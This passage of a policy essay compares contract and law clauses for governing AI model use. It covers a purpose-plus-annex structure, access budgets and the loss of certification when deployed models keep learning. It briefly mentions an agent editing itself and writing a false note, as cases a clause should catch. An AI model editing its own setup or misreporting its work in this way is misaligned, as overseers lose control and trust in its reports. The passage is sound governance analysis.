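The first clause is easy to apply but gets all three newer cases wrong. It forbids a harmless use of the product and allows the self-edit and the false note. The third describes what the provider cares about, but users can't always know in advance whether they will break it. The second seems best for most contracts, because it names an effect the provider can observe and doesn't tie the rule to one method. It would still need exceptions, since customers may want an agent to remember their preferences.

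Contracts and laws can also combine the approaches by stating the purpose in the main text and listing the permissions that satisfy it for a particular model in a dated annex. The parties revise the annex when the model changes, and until they do, the purpose is the test for any case the list doesn't cover. For a law, a regulator could maintain the annex so that legislators needn't vote on technical details such as access to log-probabilities. Someone also has to settle disputes quickly, or the developer will decide what the purpose means.

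Some purposes are already specific enough to use. Goemans and colleagues suggest asking what "an actor with given resources" could get a model to do in a given time, instead of what the model can do. An annex could express this as a budget, a number of days and a list of permitted tools. Bucknall and Trager proposed giving researchers only the access their project needs, which also means starting from the purpose and deriving the permissions from it.

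A model that keeps learning creates a further problem that better wording can't fix, because test results, safety reviews and outside approvals all refer to one exact set of weights. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of learning after release is "loss of certification", more than the computing it requires. If a lender approves a model in January and it has changed 10,000 times by March, the approval applies to a model the lender no longer uses. The contract would have to set how much the weights or memory may change before the tests are repeated, and the provider would have to keep the January version so the lender can go back to it.
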